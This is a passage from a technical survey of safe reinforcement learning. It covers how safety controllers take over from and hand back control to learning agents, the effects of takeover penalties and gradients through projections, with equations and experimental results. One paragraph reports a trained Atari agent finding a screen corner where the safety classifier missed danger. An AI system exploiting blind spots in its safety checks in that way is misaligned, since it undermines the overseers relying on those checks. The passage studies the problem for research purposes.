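where $\eta$ is the takeover threshold.

On the road with the obstacle, driving on at step 5 and braking a second later is as safe as braking at once. The difference is zero, so the learner keeps control, and the same holds at the junction. Driving on doesn't make a collision unavoidable until step 9. With exact estimates and a threshold of zero, the rule hands control to the backup at the last moment when the backup still works, so the learner can still take the side road.

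A threshold on total risk, unlike SAILR's threshold on added risk, can trigger takeovers that don't help. If the vehicle is already skidding and would crash nine times in ten whatever the controller does, a rule based on total risk takes over at every step. SAILR leaves the learner in control because the added risk is close to zero. Wagener and colleagues also prove that, among the safest rules with a threshold of zero, the one with the safest possible backup gives the learner the most room to explore before a takeover, since a better backup can safely take over later.

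For the learner, an override ends the episode. The recorded episode contains the steps before the takeover, followed by the learner's proposed action with a fixed penalty $\tilde R$ in place of the reward. The backup keeps steering the robot to safety, but its steps are left out of the learner's data. Each episode therefore contains at most one overridden step, rather than a long run of them that would dilute the gradient. However, the learner gets no practice in the states that follow a takeover, and losing the rest of the episode's rewards acts as a further penalty.

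With a penalty of −1, the method comes with two guarantees for the trained policy $\hat\pi$ when it runs without the controller:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\, P_{\mathcal G}(\pi^*) + \varepsilon,$$

$$\bar V^{\hat\pi} \le \bar Q(\mu) + \frac{\min\{\sigma + \eta,\, 2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon.$$

All values are averages over starting states. $\pi^*$ is any policy chosen for comparison, and $P_{\mathcal G}(\pi^*)$ is the discounted probability that it would trigger a takeover. $\bar V^{\hat\pi}$ is the trained policy's discounted probability of failure. $\varepsilon$ is how far the learner fell short of the best return in its training environment, and $\sigma$ limits how optimistic the controller's risk estimates can be from one step to the next.

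The first bound can be weaker when the controller takes over earlier. If the controller always takes over at step 5, the policy that uses the side road triggers it in every episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $P_{\mathcal G}$ is about 0.95, and the bound allows a loss of 190. This guarantees nothing, because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 100. If the controller waits until step 9, the same policy never triggers it, and the bound reduces to $\varepsilon$.

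The safety bound is weak because, with this discount, it multiplies the threshold by 100. Wagener and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2 in one experiment, so the bound adds 20 to a probability, which can't exceed 1. Their proof contains a tighter bound for the policy with the controller on, but it still allows a failure probability of 0.95. To keep the added risk below 1 percent, $\eta$ and $\sigma$ together would have to stay below 0.0001. Small increases in risk at each step can add up to a large risk over a long episode, even when the threshold seems cautious.

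The experiments are therefore better evidence for SAILR's safety than the bound is. In one task, a simulated point robot earns reward for following a circle at high speed, but has to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. The backup brakes it to a stop. To test a faulty controller, Wagener and colleagues gave it a model in which the robot has half its true mass and so stops in half the distance. When the controller counted only actual entries into the unsafe region, violations accumulated during training, and both the returns and the safety of the PPO policy deteriorated. They then made the estimated cost start rising half a unit before the boundary, which should make takeovers happen earlier. This version had far fewer violations, and training became stable. At top speed the robot needs 2 units to stop and the faulty model predicts 1, so the half-unit margin made a large difference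 even though it covered only half of the worst error.

Their other task uses the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot that is rewarded for forward speed and has to keep one part of its body within a height range. They compared two controllers, with eight random seeds each. One predicted the height only for the next step and ended the episode if the height would leave a slightly narrowed range. The other planned 16 steps ahead. Under the one-step controller, the robot never violated the constraint in training, but the resulting policies were consistently unsafe without the controller. Policies trained with the planning controller were safe on their own. They earned about as much reward as policies from constrained policy optimization, an established method that had orders of magnitude more violations during training.

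Wagener and colleagues think the one-step controller failed because it sometimes acted when every action led to a takeover. In that situation a tiny penalty is too small, because the learner can gain by collecting rewards first and taking the penalty later. In their counterexample, a path gives a reward of 1 and leads to an unavoidable takeover one step later, so the learner still gains by following it unless the penalty exceeds about 1.01. If the takeover came 100 steps later, discounting would raise this threshold to 2.7.

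They then varied the penalty on the half-cheetah. With both controllers, larger penalties made the policies safe earlier in training and safer without the controller, but the policies earned less reward. With the planning controller, any nonzero penalty was enough to make the learner safe, although smaller ones led to more violations during training. With the one-step controller, the penalty had to be fairly large. The two controllers differ in more than timing, but the pattern fits the idea that the learner learns less from a takeover when it could no longer have avoided it.

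### Where the controller hands back

SAILR's learner never experiences a handback. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) lets a designer vary the handback state. Each controller has a set of trigger states and a reset distribution. When the learner, called the student, enters a trigger state, the controller moves it to a safe state drawn from the reset distribution, and the student receives no reward for that step. The student learns with PPO inside a solver that keeps increasing a penalty while takeovers exceed a set tolerance.

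One task is a ten-by-ten grid with a goal and many lakes. A move goes sideways one time in five. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 6, and each step that doesn't reach it gives a reward of -0.01. The table shows the trained students' success rates without any controller.

| Controller during training | Takes over | Hands back | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | – | 76.8% |
| Soft reset 1 | 1 cell from a lake | at the previous position | 85.0% |
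| Soft reset 2 | 2 cells from a lake | at the previous position | 82.7% |
| Hard reset | 1 cell from a lake | at the start | 0% |
| Optimized curriculum | soft reset first | hard reset later | 96.0% |

Taking over one cell earlier lowered the result by about two percentage points, which is within the uncertainty of the results. Changing the handback state from the previous position to the start made training fail completely, although this hard reset also used a tolerance of zero instead of 0.1. The likely reason for the failure is that, on a map this crowded, an agent early in training that returns to the start whenever it comes near a lake does not reach the goal, so it has no reward to learn from.

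Soft resets let students find the goal, but progress then levelled off. Turchetta and colleagues explain that a student with a soft reset can recover from mistakes that would be fatal without the controller. Their solution is a teacher, a second learning program that chooses a sequence of controllers. The teacher switches to the next controller when the student's average return is high enough and takeovers are rare enough. With at most two switches, seven numbers describe the curriculum.

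The teacher finds these numbers by Bayesian optimization. It trains a new student under each candidate curriculum, fits a statistical model to the students' final performance, and uses the model to pick the next candidate. After trying 10 random candidates and 20 picked with the model, it settled on a soft reset followed by the hard reset. The hard reset was useless to a beginner, but it helped a student that could already reach the goal because it made training more like the real task. Students trained with an older curriculum method, which tried out the controllers on each student, learned more slowly and reached 57.4 percent.

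Students under any of the controllers never fell into a lake during training, while each student without one failed about 3,100 times. Finding a curriculum for the next student requires training 30 students for 110,000 steps each. Turchetta and colleagues hope to offset this extra training by reusing curricula, and they tested reuse on a second task.

In that task, a spacecraft has to land on a pad surrounded by rough ground it cannot sense. Away from the pad, the controller takes over when the craft drops below a funnel-shaped line. If the craft is 0.1 units to the side of the pad, the controller takes over at any height below 2 with the narrow funnel, but only below 0.05 with the wide one. The two funnels therefore give a rough comparison of early and late takeover with PPO, although the controller also hands back control at different positions. The teacher optimized its curriculum only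 for the standard student.

| Student | Narrow funnel (early) | Wide funnel (late) | Optimized curriculum | No controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.7% | 79.2% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| Noisy sensors | 63.2% | 78.8% | 83.4% | 86.0% |
| Smaller network | 81.7% | 72.2% | 92.1% | 94.5% |

With the narrow funnel, the standard student learned quickly and then stalled, because it never saw large parts of the state space. It learned more slowly with the wide funnel but performed better in the end. It also failed more often during training, 3.5 times on average against 0.9 with the narrow funnel. The student with the smaller network ended up performing better with the narrow funnel, so neither funnel is better for every learner. The optimized curriculum used the narrow funnel first and the wide one later, and it beat either funnel alone for all three students. Daneshmand and colleagues also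 start with a narrower safe region and widen it during training.

### Disagreeing with a teacher or doing worse than one

A controller that has a competent policy of its own can use it to decide when to take over. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compares two rules for doing this, and calls the controller's policy the teacher, $\pi_t$, and the learner the student, $\pi_s$. Under the older rule, used in EGPO (expert-guided policy optimization, 2021), the teacher takes over when it would be unlikely to choose the student's action.

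Their own method, TS2C (teacher-student shared control), looks at value. The teacher takes over when

$$V^{\pi_t}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_s}\left[Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)\right] > \varepsilon,$$

that is, when the student's action followed by the teacher's driving is worth less than the teacher's driving alone, by more than a margin $\varepsilon$ (here a threshold, unlike in SAILR's bounds). This has the same form as SAILR's rule, with reward in place of risk.

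The two rules differ most when the teacher is mediocre. Xue and colleagues describe a cautious teacher that always stays behind a slow car. A student that pulls out to overtake departs from the teacher's action, so the action-based rule stops it every time, and the training data never contain a completed overtake. The value-based rule allows the manoeuvre if its estimated value is high enough. On the road with the obstacle, the action-based rule with a teacher that always stops would prevent the learner from taking the side road, even if the controller left the learner alone until step 7.

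The value-based rule can also undervalue a good action, because it assumes that the teacher drives after the student's first action. If the teacher would drop back behind the slow car at once, pulling out has a lower value than staying behind, since it only adds a detour. The student can then overtake only if the margin is wide enough to allow each step of the manoeuvre.

Xue and colleagues prove bounds on the joint return of student and teacher. Under the action-based rule, the joint return stays within a band around the teacher's own return. Under the value-based rule, it has only a lower bound, which is tighter. The gap between the teacher's return and the lower bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$ under the value-based rule and with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ under the action-based rule. At a discount factor of 0.99, these terms are 100 and 10,000.

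The experiments compared TS2C and EGPO in a driving simulator, with 100 training scenes, 50 new scenes for testing, and four random seeds. The teachers were policies saved at three stages of an earlier PPO run. TS2C students reached a similar level within 200,000 steps whichever teacher they had, while the medium and weak teachers held EGPO students back. The TS2C teacher soon took control in only a few states, whereas the EGPO teacher kept intervening often. In three simulated control tasks, EGPO did best on a pendulum and struggled on two walking robots. The methods differ in other ways too; for instance, the TS2C teacher also takes over when several estimates of the value disagree.

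TS2C is an off-policy method based on SAC, so its learning curves say little about PPO. One of its theoretical results does carry over, because it concerns the data and not the algorithm. Let $d_{\pi_b}$ be the distribution of states in the training data and $d_{\pi_s}$ the distribution that the student would produce alone. Then

$$\|d_{\pi_b} - d_{\pi_s}\|_1 \le \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\pi_t(\cdot \mid s) - \pi_s(\cdot \mid s)\|_1,$$

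where $\beta$ is the takeover rate, weighted by how much the two policies disagree. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a rate of 0.01 and an average disagreement of 0.2, the distributions differ by at most 0.2 on a scale that ends at 2. With a rate of 0.5 the bound is 9.9, which rules out nothing. An on-policy learner that will later run without its controller therefore has reason to prefer a rule that seldom triggers.

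### A controlled test in imitation learning

None of these experiments varies only the takeover step. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, but in imitation learning, where a policy learns by copying an expert's actions and not from rewards. A robot first tries a task on its own. At some point the expert takes over and finishes the episode, and the robot then trains on the expert's part.

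In the test task, a simulated robot opens a drawer and handles an object in an unfamiliar pose. It can already open the drawer but needs help grasping the object. Zhao and colleagues fixed the takeover at six different steps and trained a copy of the same policy on the data from each, keeping the number of expert actions equal. The success rate rose from 42 percent with immediate takeover to 78 percent with takeover at step 80. An expert that takes over immediately uses a large share of its actions to open the drawer, which teaches the robot little.

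The full method adjusts the moment of takeover over successive episodes. The robot requests help when the internal features of its network differ from those in successful demonstrations by more than a threshold. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the takeover came too late, and the method lowers the threshold for later episodes. If the expert begins by doing what the robot would have done anyway, the takeover came too early, and the method raises the threshold.

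Zhao and colleagues compared this method with three others in 15 combinations of task and robot model. It had the highest success rate in 13, averaging 70 percent overall. Complete expert demonstrations, which amount to takeover at step zero, averaged 49 percent, and takeover after a visible failure averaged 47 percent. Both extremes did badly even though the simulated expert could supposedly finish the task from any of the takeover states. With a less capable expert, late takeover would probably do even worse.

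*RoG-DAgger* (2026), a study of automated driving, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It put an improved expert into a rival system without changing when that system took over, and the driving score did not improve (86.75 with the improved expert, 87.61 with the original). Its hypothesis is that frequent, premature takeovers kept the car out of the dangerous states in which a better expert would have mattered.

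For PPO, these results are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size or cause. In imitation learning, early takeover wastes expert actions on demonstrating what the robot can already do. PPO doesn't learn by copying the controller, so early takeover instead deprives it of data on what its own actions lead to, as at the junction. The expert in the drawer experiment also never handed control back, so the experiment didn't test the effects of handback.

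### Learning when to return control

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats stepping in and handing back control as a single decision, which the system learns while the robot trains. A scheduler repeatedly chooses which of three controllers operates a real robot arm next: the learner, a correction routine that steers the gripper to a point on a successful demonstration path, or a program of scripted movements based on the estimated positions of objects. The chosen controller keeps control until it finishes or runs out of time, so the scheduler also determines how long each takeover lasts. The scheduler learns from the task reward, minus penalties for using either form of assistance and for long runs. A human can still take over in an emergency.

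A scheduler like this could keep choosing whichever controller works best at the start and never detect that the learner has improved. Lin and colleagues therefore reserve regular windows in which the learner acts without assistance. The windows grow longer if the learner makes enough progress along the demonstration path without straying too far, and shorter if it behaves unsafely.

On five manipulation tasks, policies trained with the scheduler succeeded in 89.7 percent of test episodes, compared with 83.7 percent for the two best alternatives. Each task had 60 test episodes after training, which do not show how much the results would vary between training runs. In one of the alternatives, HIL-SERL, a human operator provides corrections and controlled 54 percent of the training steps, compared with 0.8 percent with the scheduler. Human and automated assistance together took up 56 percent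 of the steps with the scheduler, so the learner acted on its own less than half the time.

In a task that involves moving a ring, the learner's share of control time rose from 36 to 91 percent as its success rate went from 0 to 88 percent. When Lin and colleagues replaced the scheduler's choices with fixed probabilities, success fell from 88 to 75 percent on the ring task and from 85 to 80 percent on towel folding. Removing the scripted program reduced success to zero on both tasks, so having a capable assistant mattered more than choosing well when to switch control.

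The learner in these experiments builds on SAC, an off-policy algorithm, so it can reuse the assistants' steps, whereas PPO would have to learn mainly from the remaining 44 percent. The unassisted windows would suit PPO better than any other part of the design because they provide unbroken stretches of the learner's own behaviour. However, Lin and colleagues kept the windows in every version that had a scheduler, so the separate effect of the windows is unknown even for the off-policy learner.

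## Penalizing takeovers

A takeover penalty can make overridden steps more informative. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) combined such a penalty with human supervision on three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the learner proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and replaced the reward with a penalty. A neural network classifier trained to imitate these decisions then served as the safety controller for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

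Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so they defined a catastrophe for each game. In Pong, the learner had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it had to avoid shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it had to avoid losing a life on the first level. The Pong and Road Runner learners used A3C, an on-policy algorithm closely related to A2C. The Space Invaders learner used a version of deep Q-learning, which is off-policy.

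Without supervision, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervised learners caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, though an earlier classifier had failed. Dying at the right moment lets the learner repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. After 16 million frames, the learner found a corner of the screen where that classifier did not recognize the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

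### A penalty without blocking

For comparison, other learners still received the penalty after the human phase, but nothing blocked their actions any more. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward a learner could earn in an episode, so a learner could never gain by causing a catastrophe. These learners learned to avoid most catastrophes, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to fall to zero in any game, and they earned much less reward than the blocked learners.

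Saunders and colleagues traced the problem in Pong to forgetting. A trained A3C learner still proposed about 0.012 catastrophic moves per episode while the classifier blocked them. The rate was 0.079 when the learner always chose its most probable action, so random exploration was not the main cause. When they also switched off further learning, the rate dropped to zero. During normal training, the policy's probability of a catastrophic move kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3.

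On-policy learners are especially prone to this kind of forgetting. Once the learner avoids the penalty, its new batches contain no examples of it, and the algorithm has discarded the old ones. The learner then has to trigger the penalty again from time to time to relearn to avoid it. This does little harm if a controller blocks the unsafe action, but it means that a penalty cannot be the only protection.

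Every blocked learner also received the penalty, so the comparison measures what blocking adds to a penalty but cannot show how blocked learners would have done without one.

Human labour limited the method. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to spend as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic proposal, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to 4.4 hours. After the learner had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Had it been that high from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with ledges in rooms that learners of the time might need 100 million frames to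 reach, they estimated at least a year.

The penalty prolongs the labeling by making the learner avoid the situations that the person needs to label. In Space Invaders, after the supervisor had stopped a learner from shooting the left barrier, the learner stayed to the left of it for many episodes and never went under the other two. Waiting for it to move on would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so Saunders and colleagues started some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen.

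### Constant and squared-distance penalties

The Atari penalty was a fixed amount, which suits joystick moves because there is no natural distance between them. For continuous actions, Markgraf and colleagues use the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With $f(s,a)$ as the executed action, the two forms are

$$h_{\text{const}} = \lambda\, \mathbb{1}[a \neq f(s,a)], \qquad h_{\text{dist}} = w\, \lVert a - f(s,a) \rVert^2,$$

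where $\lambda$ and $w$ are weights that the designer chooses.

Either form can separate safe proposals from unsafe ones, so even a tiny penalty made the learner wait at the crossing when it could see the pedestrian.

A constant penalty does not distinguish between unsafe proposals. The steering policy has a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and the limit is 12 degrees, so the controller overrides nearly every proposal. A constant penalty of 1 is the same for all overridden proposals, while a squared-distance penalty of weight 0.01 varies between them and averages $0.01 \times (8^2 + 2^2) = 0.68$. Because the task reward is the same for every overridden proposal, the advantage is the average penalty minus the penalty for the proposal. The push on the mean is this advantage times $(a - 20)/2^2$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean, where $a$ is the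 proposed angle.

| | Proposal of 18 degrees | Proposal of 22 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Executed angle | 12 degrees | 12 degrees |
| Constant penalty | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage with the constant penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Squared-distance penalty | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Advantage with the squared-distance penalty | +0.32 | −0.32 |
| Push on the mean | −0.16 | −0.16 |

Both samples push the mean down towards the limit under the squared distance, whereas under the constant penalty the mean does not move until the policy samples one of the rare proposals below 12 degrees.

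Closer to the limit, the constant penalty is more effective than the squared one. When the mean proposal is 13.05 degrees, the controller allows 30 percent of proposals. Lowering the mean by a degree then reduces the expected penalty by about 0.17 if the penalty is constant and 0.03 if it is squared. The squared penalty shrinks as proposals approach the limit.

Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier studies, including one on real quadrotors, in which penalties that grew with the size of the correction often worked better than constant ones. Such a penalty also ended the stalls in Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's CartPole runs, which used SAC.

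### What the weight changes

A takeover penalty changes the learner's objective, but under projection it need not change the best behaviour. For any policy that triggers overrides, another policy could propose the actions that the controller would have executed. The vehicle would then follow the same path without a penalty. If the learner can propose exactly those actions, the penalty doesn't lower the best return it can achieve, whatever the penalty's weight.

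Learners often can't do this, because their proposals are noisy or because they can't see the constraint. Suppose each degree of steering adds 0.01 to the reward, up to the limit of 12 degrees. Without a penalty, the best policy proposes angles far above the limit, and the controller reduces them all to exactly 12. With a squared-distance penalty of weight 0.01 and a standard deviation that stays at 2, the best mean is about 10.9 degrees. With a weight of 0.1, it is 8.8. The noisy learner has to keep a margin below the limit, and the margin grows with the weight. A hidden constraint can hurt performance even more, as at the crossing with the parked van, where a large enough penalty made the vehicle wait on every visit.

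Markgraf and colleagues tested four weights with A2C, which is on-policy, with seven training runs for each weight. The pendulum task rewards staying close to a safe resting state. In the navigation task, a point robot must find the shortest path to a goal around at least one obstacle, so the best safe path runs close to the unsafe region. In the building task, the learner controls a battery and a heat pump to balance comfort against electricity costs. The table gives average returns, where higher is better, with overrides per test episode in brackets.

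| Penalty weight | Pendulum | Navigation | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −177 (170) | −19 (57) | −14.1 (17) |
| 0.1 | −33 (1) | −22 (66) | −14.1 (13) |
| 0.5 | −25 (0.5) | −41 (97) | −13.9 (7) |
| 1 | −114 (51) | −50 (100) | −13.7 (5) |
| 2 | −156 (39) | −56 (100) | −13.4 (2) |

On the pendulum, a small penalty fixed the learner's poor performance, but raising the weight from 0.5 to 2 undid most of the improvement. In the navigation task, every weight lowered the return. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing safety against performance there, and note that A2C already did well without a penalty. Overrides also became more frequent as the weight rose, so caution alone doesn't explain the lower returns. The overrides may have increased because the penalty uses the squared distance. One correction of 10 units adds as much penalty as a hundred corrections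 of 1 unit, so a learner can lower its total penalty while triggering the controller more often.

TD3, an off-policy algorithm, showed excess caution more clearly. In the building task, a weight of 1 reduced its overrides from 17 per episode to none, but its return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. On the pendulum, a weight of 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5.

The penalty can also make no difference. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) trained learners on a pendulum with a backup controller, ten times per configuration. PPO averaged 987.8 out of 1,000 without a penalty and 987.6 with one, and its trained policies needed no overrides in either case. SAC, which is off-policy, averaged 983.9 without a penalty and 984.1 with one.

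No penalty weight suits every task. *CSPO* (2026) discusses a related method that penalizes a policy when its expected safety cost exceeds a limit. In that method, a smooth penalty, such as a squared one, typically enforces the limit exactly only as its weight grows without bound, but large weights can make gradients noisier and policies too cautious. A safety controller enforces the limit itself, so a designer can choose a smaller weight, just large enough to guide learning.

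### Learning from takeovers alone

Some methods use the takeover penalty as the only reward. In *RLIF* (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback), Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give a reward of −1 for the step just before a supervisor intervenes and 0 for every other step. They reason that people can often recognize a mistake without being able to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes before a collision has not demonstrated good driving, but the agent can still learn to avoid whatever made the braking necessary.

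How well the method works depends on when the supervisor steps in. Luo and colleagues simulated some supervisors that intervened at random and others that intervened 95 percent of the time when a reference value function assigned a clearly higher value to the supervisor's action than to the learner's. On a simulated walking robot, the supervisor's own policy scored about 20 on a scale where an expert scores 100. Learners scored 103 with the value-based interventions and 19 with the random ones. The score with value-based interventions fell to 34 when the reference value function came from a weak policy's data.

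Random interventions by a strong supervisor still led to a score of 107, probably because the learner also trains on the supervisor's actions. A high score alone therefore doesn't prove that the timing of the interventions was informative.

In two tests on a real robot arm, a person intervened with a 3D mouse. The arm inserted a peg in all 20 trials after about 20 minutes of training, and unfolded a cloth in 95 percent of trials. RLIF uses an off-policy algorithm built on SAC, so that it can train on the supervisor's steps as well as the learner's.

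Luo and colleagues also prove that the learned policy's return is at most $\delta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below that of the supervisor's own policy or the reference policy behind the supervisor's judgments, whichever is better. $\delta$ is the shortfall that the supervisor tolerates, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy disagrees with those two policies. The proof assumes that the supervisor applies this standard in every state, which a supervisor who only prevents accidents does not do.

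### The policies that avoid takeovers

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, analyse what happens when that assumption fails. They describe a policy by how often it produces each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

If the learner can use any random policy, the set of all possible frequencies is a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the supervisor intervenes after action $a$ in state $s$. The intervention rate of a policy is then

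$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, \phi(s,a).$$

The intervention rate is a linear function of the frequencies, which form a polytope, so it is lowest on a face of that polytope, possibly a single corner. All policies on that face have this lowest rate, so a learner that only tries to avoid interventions has no reason to prefer one over another.

In the crossing with three actions, every policy is a point in a triangle with corners "always go", "always wait" and "always creep". If the supervisor stops only "go", the policies that avoid interventions form the edge between "always wait", which earns 0.3, and "always creep", which earns 0.4. If the supervisor also stops "wait", only the "always creep" corner remains.

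Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face:

$$\sup_{d,\,d' \in \mathcal{D}_{\min}} \langle d - d', r^\star \rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\min}$ is the face and $r^\star$ is the task reward, which the learner never receives. A small value means the supervisor is informative, in that any policy that avoids interventions is nearly as good as the best such policy. In the example, the value is 0.1 for the edge and 0 for the corner. If the value is large, the learner needs another way to choose among these policies. No rule for choosing works for every task, because whenever the face contains more than one point, some task reward makes the chosen point worse than another.

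In longer episodes, the face also excludes some actions that never trigger an intervention themselves. For example, it excludes driving fast if that leads to a state where every action triggers one.

In Pronovost and colleagues' lunar lander task, the supervisor stops the simulated craft if it descends too fast near the ground. A craft can avoid this by landing gently or by staying away from the ground, and RLIF learned to stay away. RLIF's underlying algorithm adds a bonus for random behaviour. Pronovost and colleagues prove that when this bonus is very small, RLIF amounts to learning with zero task reward among the policies that avoid interventions, so it doesn't reward landing over staying away.

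### Choosing among them with a prior policy

Their remedy, RIFT (residual intervention fine-tuning), starts from a prior policy $\pi_0$ that already knows something about the task, for example from imitating demonstrations. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big( -\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\, \|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big] \Big)\right],$$

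where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy departs from the prior one and $\omega$ is a small weight. Interventions rule out some behaviour, and the prior policy decides among the rest. Suppose the prior policy at the crossing goes with probability 0.5, waits with 0.1 and creeps with 0.4, and the supervisor stops only "go". With a very small $\omega$, RIFT keeps the ratio of the two remaining actions, so it creeps 80 percent of the time and earns 0.38 on average. RLIF would choose each half the time and earn 0.35. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that the best policy under an objective like this, with a penalty centred on the prior policy, never has a higher intervention rate than the prior policy. With RLIF, the rate can get worse if the bonus for random behaviour is too large.

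They tested this with simulated supervisors that could only end an episode. In the next table, the lunar lander's supervisor judged actions by their value. The success rates are for trained policies without a supervisor.

| Supervisor during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes immediately | 62% | 99% |
| Intervenes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for intervention | 20% | 95% |
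| Gives a false alarm in about 90% of successful episodes | 67% | 91% |
| Gives a false alarm in about 99% of successful episodes | 59% | 61% |

Missed interventions do little harm to RIFT because they only shrink the average penalty. False alarms do more harm because each one ends the episode and removes all later steps from the data. RIFT also did better than RLIF on a simulated running robot and a walking robot, especially when the supervisor was uninformative and the prior policy was good. The comparison puts RLIF at some disadvantage, because its original form also trains on the supervisor's corrections.

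RIFT depends on its prior policy. Pronovost and colleagues built a prior policy that had learned only from interventions, so it contained no further information about the task. This policy landed successfully nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed that rate. The value of $\omega$ mattered less, and results were near-optimal over a range of one to two orders of magnitude.

The learner in all these experiments was a version of SAC, which is off-policy and can reuse old intervention data. The geometry concerns the objective, so it also applies to PPO, but the success rates may not carry over. A task reward also gives a PPO learner another way to choose among the policies on the face, because it favors those that land the craft. A large penalty may still keep the learner from discovering that reward. If most early approaches end in a takeover, it can learn to stay away from the ground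 before it has ever landed, much as the Space Invaders learner stayed beside the first barrier.

### When ending the episode is a penalty

A program can penalize takeovers without a penalty term. If it ends the episode at a takeover and marks the step as terminal, the learner loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted future reward is 99, so a terminal takeover lowers the return from that step by 99 even if the explicit penalty is zero.

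Pronovost and colleagues showed the effect on the lunar lander. They set the intervention penalty to zero, so fine-tuning should have left the prior policy unchanged. But because takeovers still counted as terminal, the learner avoided them anyway, and its success rate collapsed.

They avoid this by marking the step as truncated, which means that the recording stops but the task does not. If $e$ is 1 at an intervention and 0 otherwise, the critic's target at the last step changes as follows:

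$$\text{terminal: } -e, \qquad \text{truncated: } -e + \gamma V(s').$$

The truncated version keeps the estimated value of the state $s'$ that the learner reached, so the only penalty for the takeover is the one the designer chose. PPO can do the same by keeping $\gamma V(s')$ in the residual for the last step. SAILR, by contrast, deliberately ends the learner's episode.

With truncation, the result depends on the critic's estimate for $s'$. If the supervisor always stops the learner there, the data never include what would have happened next, and the critic has to extrapolate from other states. An estimate that is too high weakens or even cancels the takeover penalty, and one that is too low brings back some of the hidden penalty.

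## Keeping a gradient through the override and learning from the controller's actions

A takeover penalty reaches the learner through the reward, where it is mixed with noise from the surrounding rewards. If the safety controller is a known mathematical function, the training program can instead calculate how changing the proposed action would change the executed one, and use that to update the policy. There is no such function for a human supervisor or an emergency brake, but the learner can still treat their logged actions as examples.

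### Differentiating through a projection

When the controller is part of the environment, TD3 follows a critic that is flat wherever many proposed actions lead to the same executed action. Markgraf and colleagues compare this arrangement with making the projection the last layer of the policy. In the second arrangement, the critic evaluates only executed actions, so it no longer has to learn the flat region.

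To update the policy, the program has to work backwards through the projection. With $f(s,a)$ as the executed action, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta f(s, \pi_\theta(s)) = \nabla_a f(s,a)\; \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s).$$

The first factor on the right is how much the executed action changes when the proposal changes. A projection rarely has an explicit formula, because it is the solution of an optimization problem. But that solution satisfies a set of equations called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, and differentiating them gives how it changes with the proposal. Software for differentiable optimization layers does this automatically.

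The flat region then reappears in that first factor. Where the boundary of the safe set is flat and $n$ is the unit vector pointing straight out of it, the factor for an unsafe proposal is

$$\nabla_a f(s,a) = I - n n^\top,$$

which removes whatever part of a change lies along $n$, the direction of the correction. Take the vehicle with limits of 12 degrees on steering and 2 m/s² on acceleration. For a proposal of 20 degrees and 1 m/s², the factor is 0 for steering and 1 for acceleration. For a proposal that breaks both limits it is 0 for both. The critic may have learned correctly that 10 degrees would be better than 12, but the program multiplies that slope by zero before it reaches the policy.

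This is worse than a flat critic in one respect, because the derivative of the projection is exact and so lacks the slope that an imperfect critic can have by accident. The results of Markgraf and colleagues fit this. With TD3, differentiating through the projection gave a slightly better return on the pendulum than leaving the controller in the environment, but a clearly worse return on the other three tasks, where several training runs never converged.

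### A distance loss and a penalty critic

Adding a takeover penalty to the reward cannot restore the gradient, because the penalty changes the critic but the gradient is still multiplied by zero. Markgraf and colleagues tested two fixes that bypass the projection.

The first, which they took from earlier work, adds a loss to each policy update:

$$c\,\lVert \pi_\theta(s) - f(s,\pi_\theta(s)) \rVert^2,$$

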